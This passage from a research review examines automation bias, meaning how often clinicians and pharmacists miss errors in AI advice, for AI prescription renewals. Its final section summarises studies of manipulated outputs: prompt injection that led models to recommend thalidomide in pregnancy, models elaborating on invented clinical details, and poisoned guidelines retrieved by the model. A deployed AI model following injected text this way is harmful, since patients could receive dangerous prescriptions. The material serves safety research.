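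A second analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, examined cognitive load, the mental effort the task took. According to the summary in Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students found the complex scenarios more demanding, but those who made omission errors experienced lower load than those who did not. This is the opposite of what would happen if overload caused the errors. Load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

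The students who missed errors may have left the searching to the alerts and not thought very hard. It could also be that noticing a dangerous interaction gave the other students more to think about. Either way, the results do not rule out overload in a real clinic, because the students had no other patients waiting and the complex scenarios may not have been difficult enough to test for it. Even without alerts, students made about as many omission errors in complex scenarios as in simple ones.

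The evidence that alerts reduce searching is stronger. In their 2019 analysis, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used logs of which drug entries the students opened and for how long, excluding the interrupted scenarios. Students opened the reference at least once in 64.7% of scenarios, and 11 of the 120 never opened it. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when they had no software.

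In the scenarios where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct alerts. Students who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time on it, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. With wrong alerts, students who made commission errors spent 23.6% of their time on it, compared with 29.7% for those who made no errors.

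Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reading less made the students miss more. This is plausible, because the reference was the main way to find an error a student did not already know about. However, the students chose how much to read, and those who read more may have been better at spotting errors anyway. The gaps of four to six points are also small. It is also puzzling that students spent a much smaller share of their time on the reference in complex scenarios (19.5%, compared with 33.6% in simple ones) without becoming more vulnerable to wrong alerts.

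Many students opened the right entry and still made the error. When the software had missed the dangerous medicine, 46% of those who looked it up prescribed it anyway. When a false alert appeared, 45.9% of those who opened the entry contradicting it still followed the alert. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A physician might do the same with apixaban, reading "kidney function stable" in the summary, then opening the kidney results, glancing at the numbers and closing them.

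The software is responsible for only part of these errors. With no alerts, 35% of the students who looked up the dangerous medicine still prescribed it, perhaps because they skimmed the entry or did not understand how it applied to the patient. With wrong alerts, the figure was 11 points higher. For anyone auditing a review process, a log entry for opening a record is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked it.

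PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* lists more basic causes that could explain both reduced searching and inattentive reading. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, they often believe that technology analyses information better than they do, and they may make less effort when a machine shares the work. The students' behaviour fits all of these. It was reasonable for them to believe the alerts, which the researchers had described as highly accurate, but they were wrong to let that belief replace a check that took perhaps a minute.

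### General practitioners who answered first

The students saw an alert as soon as they entered a prescription, so it is hard to know what each of them would have done without it. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis at City University London, reports an experiment that recorded this directly. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the experiment as a journal article in 2014. Twenty-six general practitioners (GPs) in the UK's National Health Service each wrote prescriptions for 20 scenarios. After each answer, they saw advice from a simulated decision support system and could change their prescription. The advice was right in 70% of cases and wrong in the rest.

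The GPs gave 520 answers. They were right in 262 cases (50.4%) before seeing the advice and in 303 (58.3%) afterwards. They changed a wrong answer to a right one 68 times and a right answer to a wrong one 27 times.

Those 27 cases are 17.3% of the 156 in which the advice was wrong. People usually quote them as 5.2% of all 520 cases, which makes the problem look small because in most of those cases the advice was right and gave the GP no reason to abandon a correct answer.

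Even this figure understates how easily wrong advice displaces a right answer, because it includes cases where the GP was already wrong and had no right answer to give up. Goddard does not report how many of the 156 cases began with a correct answer. It was probably about 79, because the cases with wrong advice were chosen at random and the GPs were right about half the time. On that estimate, the GPs gave up about a third of the correct answers that wrong advice contradicted (27 ÷ 79 is 34%).

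By the same reasoning, about 180 of the 364 correct pieces of advice would have gone to GPs whose own answer was wrong, and the GPs corrected themselves in 68 of these cases, or 38%. So they gave up their own answer almost as readily for wrong advice as for right advice. Goddard's statistical test supports this, since the GPs distinguished good advice from bad no better than chance. The advice improved their prescribing because it was usually right, and they did little to filter out the wrong advice.

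Goddard also found that GPs who trusted the simulator changed more answers than those who distrusted it, and that less experienced GPs changed more than experienced ones. GPs were also more likely to change an answer they had felt unsure of. None of these factors clearly predicted who would abandon a *correct* answer, but 27 cases are too few to say much about that. Four GPs said afterwards that they had found the simulator unreliable, yet two of them had still given up at least one correct answer because of it.

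The sample was small and may have been unusual. In the largest round of recruitment, Goddard's invitation went to 3,005 people, and only 23 clicked through to the study website. Too few GPs took part for a planned test of time pressure.

The GPs seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the students, who followed 64% of false alerts. The GPs had more experience and had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but the scenarios and the type of advice also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice might help, but it needs to be tested separately.

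### Wrong advice from language models

An alert is usually a line or two long, but a language model can give several paragraphs of confident argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Trials have shown that physicians follow wrong advice from language models too.

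*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got unaltered recommendations.

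Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

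These averages probably understate how much wrong advice affects someone who reads it, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If all the damage occurred in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% in each group consulted it.

A more serious limitation of the trial is that no group worked without AI. The physicians with flawed advice were misled in some cases, but they also missed the good advice that the other group received in those cases. The 14-point difference combines these two effects. Only the first is automation bias and would be a reason to think that the physicians would have done better alone. Lyell and colleagues avoided this problem by including scenarios with no alerts.

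How much of the 14 points comes from physicians being misled depends on how much good advice helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. If good advice adds so little, most of the 14 points must come from physicians being misled. But the same article suggests that physicians may benefit more if they have had training in AI, as everyone in the Pakistani trial had. The true share is somewhere in between, and the published figures are not enough to determine it.

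In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic design with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician saw flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. Those who also saw a rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The trial tested a remedy, but its result implies that physicians without the ratings were still missing errors they could have caught.

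A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues more closely resembles reviewing a finished output. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Such an error might be telling a patient on apixaban that ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee.

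According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately correct any given error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The physicians did not write replies from scratch for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same mistakes they would have made on their own. But a clinic that relies on physicians to stop bad drafts most needs to know the catch rate, whatever the reason for the misses.

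### What carries over to practising prescribers

Experienced prescribers know more than students and should find some errors without looking anything up. The best evidence on how much experience helps comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was considerably smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

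Experience with prescribing alerts may also teach people to ignore the software. Pulse Today's *GPs only act on 2% of computer prescribing alerts, says study* reports on an older NHS study of GPs at work. The researchers thought GPs might ignore alerts partly because they tended to appear at the very end of the prescribing process. The 2% figure is far lower than the 64% of false alerts that students obeyed, which suggests that commission errors of that kind are much rarer in practice. It is less reassuring about omission errors, because a GP who dismisses almost every alert may still assume that a prescription with no alert is safe.

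Participants in a simulation may take less care than they would with a patient, because nobody can be harmed. They may also take more care, because they know that researchers are watching and they have only a few cases. Studies of real use give a more mixed picture than the experiments. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system, who used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

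Clinicians discard most of the drafts that a language model writes for them, but this does not show that they find the errors in the drafts they keep. They may discard a draft simply because it is too long. A physician reviewing AI renewals also has less freedom to ignore the output, because each renewal needs a decision.

The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides good and more direct evidence that physicians were not pasting in the chatbot's assessments. It compared the notes of physicians who had help from the chatbot with the notes of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could do little better than guess which were which, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The comparison is little evidence of what physicians would do when the chatbot was wrong, because rare errors would hardly change the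 overall pattern of the notes.

The experiments also contain far more errors than a usable product would. Wrong advice appeared in half of the students' scenarios with alerts, 30% of the GPs' scenarios, half of the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received flawed advice, and 4 of the 18 patient messages. Researchers need this many errors to get a result from so few participants. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier research in which people relied more on automation when it was highly accurate. If that holds for prescribing, prescribers in a clinic could catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

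However, patients can be safer even when physicians catch a smaller share of errors, if the software makes fewer of them. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 renewals and the reviewing physician catches 22, which is the students' rate when the alerts had missed the dangerous medicine. Then 78 wrong renewals go through. If a better system makes only 10 errors and the physician has stopped looking, all 10 go through. Patients are much safer with the second system, although the review contributes nothing. A review that catches nothing is acceptable for accidental errors as long as they stay rare, but it offers no protection against deliberate manipulation of the output, because an attacker can add errors to a system that makes almost none of its own.

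The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies asked a physician to approve a queue of finished renewals. The two experiments on prescribing predate modern language models, and the trials with language models concerned diagnosis and patient messages. A physician reviewing renewals has been told to check them, and so might be more careful than someone who consults optional advice. Pharmacists are in a similar position, and researchers have tested them separately. But the students always had the information they needed within reach, and a physician reviewing renewals may not.

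So none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for a particular clinic. There is stronger evidence for the general finding that people miss a large share of the software's errors, even when they can see a correct source and have been told that the software may be wrong. This finding appears among students, GPs, radiologists and AI-trained physicians, and with software ranging from simple alerts to language models.

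The Pakistani trial also provides evidence on manipulated outputs, although its researchers did not present it that way. They altered ChatGPT's recommendations before the physicians read them, much as an attacker might. The altered recommendations misled physicians even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output.

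## What pharmacists do when AI helps them verify

Pharmacists make two checks before a patient gets a medicine. In the suitability check, the pharmacist decides whether the prescribed medicine and dose are right for the patient. In the container check, the pharmacist looks at the filled bottle to confirm that its contents match the prescription. Researchers call both checks "verification", so a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about the other.

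According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the suitability check in US hospitals covers the new medicine's dose, route, frequency and duration, as well as the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines. Inspectors expect a pharmacist to do this check for nearly every order before the hospital dispenses the medicine.

The container check cannot reveal a bad prescription. If a frail patient should be taking 2.5 mg of apixaban but the prescription says 5 mg, a bottle of 5 mg tablets will pass. PSQH describes a case in which a pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart medicine, in the order-entry system instead of Dilantin, an epilepsy medicine. Pills checked against that entry would have matched it.

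An AI system that renews prescriptions will mostly make errors that only the suitability check can catch. The most tightly controlled experiment on pharmacists and AI tested the container check instead, but it still shows how pharmacists respond to advice they know can be wrong.

### Comparing pills with a picture

Two papers from the University of Michigan report the same experiment with the same 30 pharmacists, although they look like separate randomised trials. Any agreement between them is therefore not a replication. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) analyses the pharmacists' decisions and how long they took. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses their eye movements.

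The pharmacists, half of whom worked in community pharmacies, each did 200 mock checks online in about an hour. The screen showed a reference image of the correct pill beside a photograph of a filled bottle, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the bottle. They did 100 checks with AI help and 100 without, in random order. In each set of 100, 24 bottles held the wrong medicine.

The AI was an image-recognition network, not a language model. It showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. Four green ticks meant "accept", and any red cross meant "reject". Fifteen pharmacists saw only these marks. The other 15 also saw an uncertainty display, which the researchers produced by running the network 50 times on each photograph with some of its connections randomly switched off. The display showed a sharp peak, indicating high confidence, when the runs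 gave similar probabilities, and was flat when they disagreed.

This model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The researchers deliberately included photographs that it got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. Its advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles, because in three cases the pill was wrong and the model misidentified it but still recommended rejecting it.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. Without AI, there was no advice to group the bottles by, so each figure covers either all the wrong bottles or all the right ones.

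| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | Ticks and crosses only | With uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine, AI advises reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine, AI advises accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right medicine, AI advises accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine, AI advises reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

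The second row, where the AI approves the wrong medicine, matters most for patients. Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists against this bad advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions. The group with the display got 25 right and the other group got 23. A simple 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 30 runs from 59% to 88%, which includes both the result with the display and the result without AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether the display helps when the AI approves a wrong medicine, or even whether the approval makes pharmacists less accurate than they are without AI.

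The evidence that false alarms misled pharmacists is stronger. Without AI, they rejected 5.4% of the bottles that held the right medicine. When the AI wrongly advised rejection, this rose to 18.8% with only ticks and crosses and 13.8% with the display. These are commission errors, but fairly harmless ones, since somebody usually checks the bottle again.

The AI seems to have made patients safer. With the first two rows combined, pharmacists caught about 91% of the wrong medicines with ticks and crosses only and 95% with the display, compared with 81.2% without AI. Most of this benefit arose because the AI was right about 22 of the 24. The comparison is less reliable because the checks without AI used different photographs, which may have been harder.

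Lester and colleagues suggest that the display made pharmacists doubt the AI, so they rejected more bottles of every kind. This fits the first three rows of the table but not the fourth, where the group with the display rejected fewer of the correct medicines. Perhaps some pharmacists noticed the model's uncertainty and relied on their own visual check, as such a display is meant to encourage.

The group with the display also decided faster in all four situations, by between 0.26 seconds (4.82 against 5.08) and 1.92 seconds (5.80 against 7.72). However, that group was younger (average age 36, compared with 43), and only one of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. With 15 people in each group, age or experience could explain some of the difference in speed.

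### Where the pharmacists looked

The medical students who prescribed with alerts opened the drug reference less than those without. Tsai and colleagues tracked pharmacists' eyes through webcams and found no such drop. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the bottle about as often with ticks and crosses as without any AI, and slightly more often with the uncertainty display. One likely reason is that the photograph was right beside the advice, so they did not have to open anything to see it.

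The AI changed where pharmacists looked first. They looked first at the reference image in 74% of checks without AI, and at the ticks and crosses in about 42% of checks with it. This could matter if seeing the AI's answer first affects how a pharmacist interprets the pills, but eye movements cannot show whether it does.

Tsai and colleagues also found that pharmacists looked longer at the bottle when the advice was unhelpful, with a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81 when it was helpful. Of the 18 unhelpful pieces of advice, 16 were false alarms, so the result mostly shows that pharmacists look longer when they see a red cross on a pill that seems fine. It provides very little evidence that they look harder when the AI approves the wrong medicine, which happened with only two bottles.

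The two papers describe the same sessions but recommend different designs. Lester and colleagues favour the uncertainty display because the group that had it caught more wrong medicines. Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler ticks and crosses because pharmacists with the uncertainty display spent longer looking at the bottle. The researchers interpret this as extra mental effort, but looking longer at the pills may be desirable in a safety check.

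*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a third paper from the experiment, reports that the screen told pharmacists after every check whether their decision had been correct. They then rated their trust in the AI, which fell more after an error than it rose after a success. This feedback probably made them more alert than they would be at work, where a pharmacist who accepts the wrong medicine on the AI's advice usually isn't told and so has no reason to trust the AI less.

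The mix of bottles was also unrealistic. Almost a quarter held the wrong medicine, whereas Lester and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5% of prescriptions in US community pharmacies involve a dispensing error. An average community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, and it is harder to stay vigilant through a week with so few errors than through an hour with frequent ones.

### Pharmacists working with a language model

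Two studies tested the suitability check by comparing a pharmacist alone, a language model alone and both together. In one, Ong and colleagues gave six pharmacists from two hospitals in Singapore complicated fictional cases, with a median of 13 medicine orders per patient. The 40 cases contained 91 errors adapted from hospital records. Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a similar number of different cases with written output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They had an hour and a half for each set. To be credited with finding an error, they had to name the medicine and propose an acceptable remedy that did not put the patient at risk.

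In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two pharmacists with one to two years of experience review 213 real prescriptions from a hospital in Shanghai. Each pharmacist reviewed about half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with Qwen3-14B, a language model small enough to run on the hospital's own server. For each medicine, the system looked up the official package insert and gave the model the relevant text. Senior pharmacists judged 62 of the 213 prescriptions inappropriate.

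| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues: errors found | 46% | about 50% | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues: inappropriate prescriptions found | 55% (34 of 62) | 100% (62 of 62) | 98% (61 of 62) |
| Liu and colleagues: appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged | 6.0% (9 of 151) | 9.9% (15 of 151) | 3.3% (5 of 151) |

Pharmacists working with the model did best in Singapore, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the 15-point gain over pharmacists alone may be due to chance. The model appeared to help most with errors that could cause serious harm. Pharmacists working with it found 66% of these, about 1.5 times the share they found alone.

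However, pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the model (43%) than alone (52%). Ong and colleagues point out that the model's training data were broad rather than restricted to carefully selected medication content or the latest dosing guidelines. They compare the result with earlier research in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. With so few pharmacists, this difference too could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it is a serious problem for a medicine like apixaban, where much of the difficulty is choosing the dose.

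In Shanghai, the gain over pharmacists alone was much larger and statistically significant. The model alone flagged every inappropriate prescription, so the pharmacists could not improve its catch rate, and they slightly reduced it by dismissing one correct alert. They helped by dismissing 10 of its 15 false alerts, but they accepted the other five.

This is a good result for the model, but it covers a limited range of errors. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, a medicine did not fit the recorded diagnosis. None contained a clinically significant interaction between medicines. The model had no access to kidney function, allergies or previous medicines, so it could not have determined whether a dose of apixaban was too high for a patient whose kidney function had recently declined.

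The pharmacists might also have treated the alerts differently if errors had been rarer. They accepted 86% of alerts in a sample where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate. In the earlier example of 10,000 prescriptions with 100 errors, a model with the same accuracy would flag all 100 errors and about 980 correct prescriptions, so only about one alert in eleven would point to a real error. Pharmacists who mostly see false alerts may start to dismiss real ones.

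*Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) found that language models consistently outperformed pharmacists on prescription-review cases from eight training textbooks, but left testing the two together to future research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-14B are far behind the best models available in December 2026. A newer model would probably find more errors on its own, leaving the pharmacist to catch mainly those that depend on information the model does not have.

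### When no alert is taken as approval

In the Shanghai study, a pharmacist still opened every prescription. Screening systems go further by deciding which orders the pharmacist sees first, or whether the pharmacist needs to see them at all. The reason is that clinicians override most alerts. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, cite a finding that clinicians in large South Korean hospitals overrode 73% of alerts from the national drug-safety system. In studies elsewhere, the figure ranged from 62% to 95%.

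One system screens orders for apixaban and other anticoagulants. It first applies 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions. An order that breaks any rule gets a risk score of 1. For every other order, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that a pharmacist would need to intervene. Pharmacists see the flagged orders on a dashboard, with the reason for each alert.

On two days in 2024, the system flagged 88 of the 466 anticoagulant orders at the hospital that developed it, including all 12 that pharmacists judged to need intervention. Across that hospital and two others, it flagged all 120 such orders. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and Jeong and colleagues advise caution because the tests were short. An older system that Corny and colleagues tested caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention,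 according to the review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

A system like this can also learn to miss the same errors as the pharmacists whose work it was trained on. Jeong and colleagues trained their model on 75,200 orders from 2020, of which pharmacists had marked 1.1% as errors during routine work. When at least two pharmacists reviewed every order at the same hospital in 2024, they found errors in 2.6%. Prescribing may have changed between those years, and the 2.6% is based on only 12 errors. But if routine review missed some errors in 2020, the model learned to treat those orders as normal. The system's hand-written rules can catch such errors only if a rule covers them.

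Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that when a selective system lets most orders through without interruption, pharmacists come to read the absence of an alert as a sign that the order is correct. They then question these orders less, although the software may have had no information about the problem. The software can also get worse without anyone noticing, because prescribing habits and patients change after its developers train it. Pharmacists still see few alerts, so they have no reason to become more careful. When harm appears, it is spread over many patients and hard to trace to one missed check.

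The editorial also warns managers not to treat fewer alerts as evidence of safer care. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai that lets orders with mild warnings through automatically, sends potentially severe problems to a pharmacist and blocks life-threatening ones. The share of prescriptions that needed a pharmacist's approval fell after the hospital introduced the system and levelled off at about 3.7%. Doctors may well have learned to prescribe better, but managers cannot tell from the number of alerts how many harmful orders got through because no rule covered them.

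Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues report no data of their own. They cite Lyell and colleagues for the claim that automation bias affects pharmacists' oversight, but that study tested medical students. The students missed dangerous medicines more often when the software failed to flag them. However, the same scenarios also contained a false alert that may have distracted them, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the missing alert.

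The figures from Liu and colleagues provide a more direct test with pharmacists, although the researchers did not present them that way. With the model's help, the pharmacists judged 66 prescriptions inappropriate (61 correctly and 5 wrongly). They also accepted 66 of its alerts, so they objected to none of the 136 prescriptions it left unflagged. They were quicker with the model on every one of the 213 prescriptions, including these 136. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12.

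We would expect this if the pharmacists took the lack of a flag as approval. We would also expect it if they checked properly, because all 136 prescriptions were appropriate and the system saved them from looking up package inserts. A sample that included wrong prescriptions the model had missed could distinguish these explanations, but the model missed none in this one. Liu and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

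Another design has pharmacists decide before they see any advice from the AI. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tested this with 50 pharmacists on the container check. In one set of 100 bottles, the AI's advice appeared only after the pharmacist had accepted or rejected the bottle, and only if the AI disagreed. Pharmacists lost the most trust when the AI wrongly objected after they had accepted the right medicine. The study mainly measured changes in trust, so it doesn't show whether deciding first helps pharmacists catch more errors. They might look less carefully if they expect the AI to object to any mistake.

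### The catch rate for AI-written prescriptions

In all of these studies, the AI helped the pharmacist check something it had not produced. With AI renewals, the AI produces the prescription and the pharmacist checks it, often without any software that could flag an error. None of the studies measured how many wrong prescriptions pharmacists catch when they know an AI system wrote them.

Pharmacists might check a prescription more carefully if it has an AI label, which Utah requires on renewals from Doctronic, especially after they have seen the system make a mistake. They might also check it less carefully. Kim, Marshall and colleagues report that the 30 pharmacists in the Michigan experiment scored an average of 72 out of 100 for their general tendency to trust automated technology.

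Pharmacists working alone caught 46% of errors in Singapore and 55% in Shanghai, but these rates should not be applied to US community pharmacists. The Singapore pharmacists had detailed clinical notes, and the Shanghai pharmacists could see the diagnosis. Most of the Shanghai errors were mismatches between the medicine and the diagnosis, which a US community pharmacist can rarely spot without knowing the diagnosis. If a physician has already reviewed the renewals, the remaining errors will also be harder to find.

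*The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* examined 1,733 papers on AI in pharmacy practice and found that only 265 discussed risks to patients. Those papers described what might go wrong rather than harm that had happened to particular people.

An experiment could measure the catch rate fairly easily. Researchers would give pharmacists a realistic queue of renewals, a few of them wrong, and label a random half as AI-generated. Some pharmacists would see only the order and the dispensing record, while others could also open the patient's laboratory results. This would show whether the label changes how carefully pharmacists check, and how many errors they miss because they can't see the laboratory results.

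## How a manipulated output reaches the reviewer

Researchers planted the errors in most of these experiments, but other people can plant errors in a working system. They only need to change something the AI system works from, not the prescription itself.

Language models are vulnerable to manipulation partly because they receive both instructions and data as text. Conventional software can keep the two separate. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, explained in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that language models cannot inherently tell them apart. In prompt injection, someone places text in the model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, through the user's own message, from indirect injection, which can come through a document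 that the model reads. A patient can also manipulate the output without prompt injection, by lying.

### False statements by the patient

Patients can easily mislead a renewal system, and may have ordinary reasons to do so. A patient on apixaban might hide a recent bleed because they fear losing the medicine or cannot afford an appointment. Anyone who passes the identity check as the patient could do the same. The resulting renewal has the same drug and dose as before, but the case should have gone to a physician.

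In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic ask apixaban patients about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal, and escalate if they answer yes to any question. These questions should help patients who would otherwise forget to mention a bleed, but they do not stop a patient who falsely answers no to all of them. The system must also escalate cases with conflicting information, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). However, it will not find a conflict if the only record of the bleed is in a hospital file that it cannot open.

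The reviewing physician then sees a complete interview with reassuring answers. In a clinic they might notice bruises or a hesitant reply, but a text conversation shows neither.

The system can also make a false statement look more reliable. Suppose a patient writes that a cardiologist checked their kidneys last month and found them normal. If the AI summary reads "renal function recently assessed, normal", the physician may mistake the patient's claim for a laboratory result.

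In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues tested how language models respond to false details. They wrote 300 short fictional cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. Without a warning in the prompt, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding a warning reduced the average rate across models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Omar said that false details misled the models whether the errors were intentional or accidental.

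Respan, a software vendor, reports that a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* found that the newer GPT-5 did no better without the warning, with a rate of 65% compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

These rates describe what the models wrote, and no physician acted on it. The cases may also seem artificial. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, lists "intentional misrepresentation" as a problem with some tests of this general type. That objection is fair for estimates of ordinary errors, but manipulative patients do misrepresent things intentionally.

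In one respect the test was easier than detecting a real lie. A model could in principle use medical knowledge to identify a disease that does not exist, but it could not use that knowledge to find out that this patient bled last month.

### Messages altered on their way to the model

Someone can also alter an honest patient's words before the model receives them, for example through a malicious browser extension or a compromised supplier whose software handles the messages. The patient may see nothing unusual on their screen.

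Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of tampering in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December. They tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) in 12 scenarios. In a milder scenario, the manipulation aimed to make the model recommend red ginseng to a patient with diabetes. In an extreme one, it aimed to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea.

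The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with tampering and three times without, for 216 conversations in total. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with tampering (94.4%) and 4 of the 108 without (3.7%). With tampering, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations. In 75 of the 108 tampered conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted to the final exchange, after the patient had asked about safety.

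The success rate was also above 90% in the most dangerous scenarios, although the paper's counts for the two higher harm levels do not match its list of scenarios. The 108 conversations repeat 36 combinations of model and scenario, so they are weaker evidence than 108 independent conversations would be. The difference from the untampered conversations is still far too large to be due to chance.

In October 2025 the researchers tested a refined version of the attack on three leading models, using the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. None of them recommended it without tampering. With only five runs per model, five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%. Newer models had replaced all three by December 2026, so these figures do not measure how often current models would fail.

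The experiment included no clinician, so its success rates measure only how often the model was misled. A physician who knew that the patient was pregnant would almost certainly refuse to prescribe thalidomide, but would be less likely to question the renewal of a familiar tablet at its usual dose. The records the system kept would also affect what the physician could notice. A full transcript might contain the added text, while a summary might contain only the resulting recommendation.

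### Altered documents and retrieved pages

Many medical AI systems look up guidelines, web pages or parts of the patient's record before they answer. Someone who can edit one of these sources can influence the answer without using the system. They could be an employee with access to a hospital's document library, or an outsider who has broken into it. A patient can also submit an altered letter or photograph.

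Unlike an altered letter, which affects one patient, an altered guideline can affect every patient for whom the system retrieves it. For example, a guideline on apixaban might no longer mention that some older patients with poor kidney function need a lower dose. The reviewer would see a recommendation for the standard dose, with a citation that might make it look more trustworthy. Opening the cited guideline would not reveal the error, because the guideline would contain the same error.

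*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise altered guidelines. For each of 500 fictional hospital cases, 21 models had to choose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful or misleading change.

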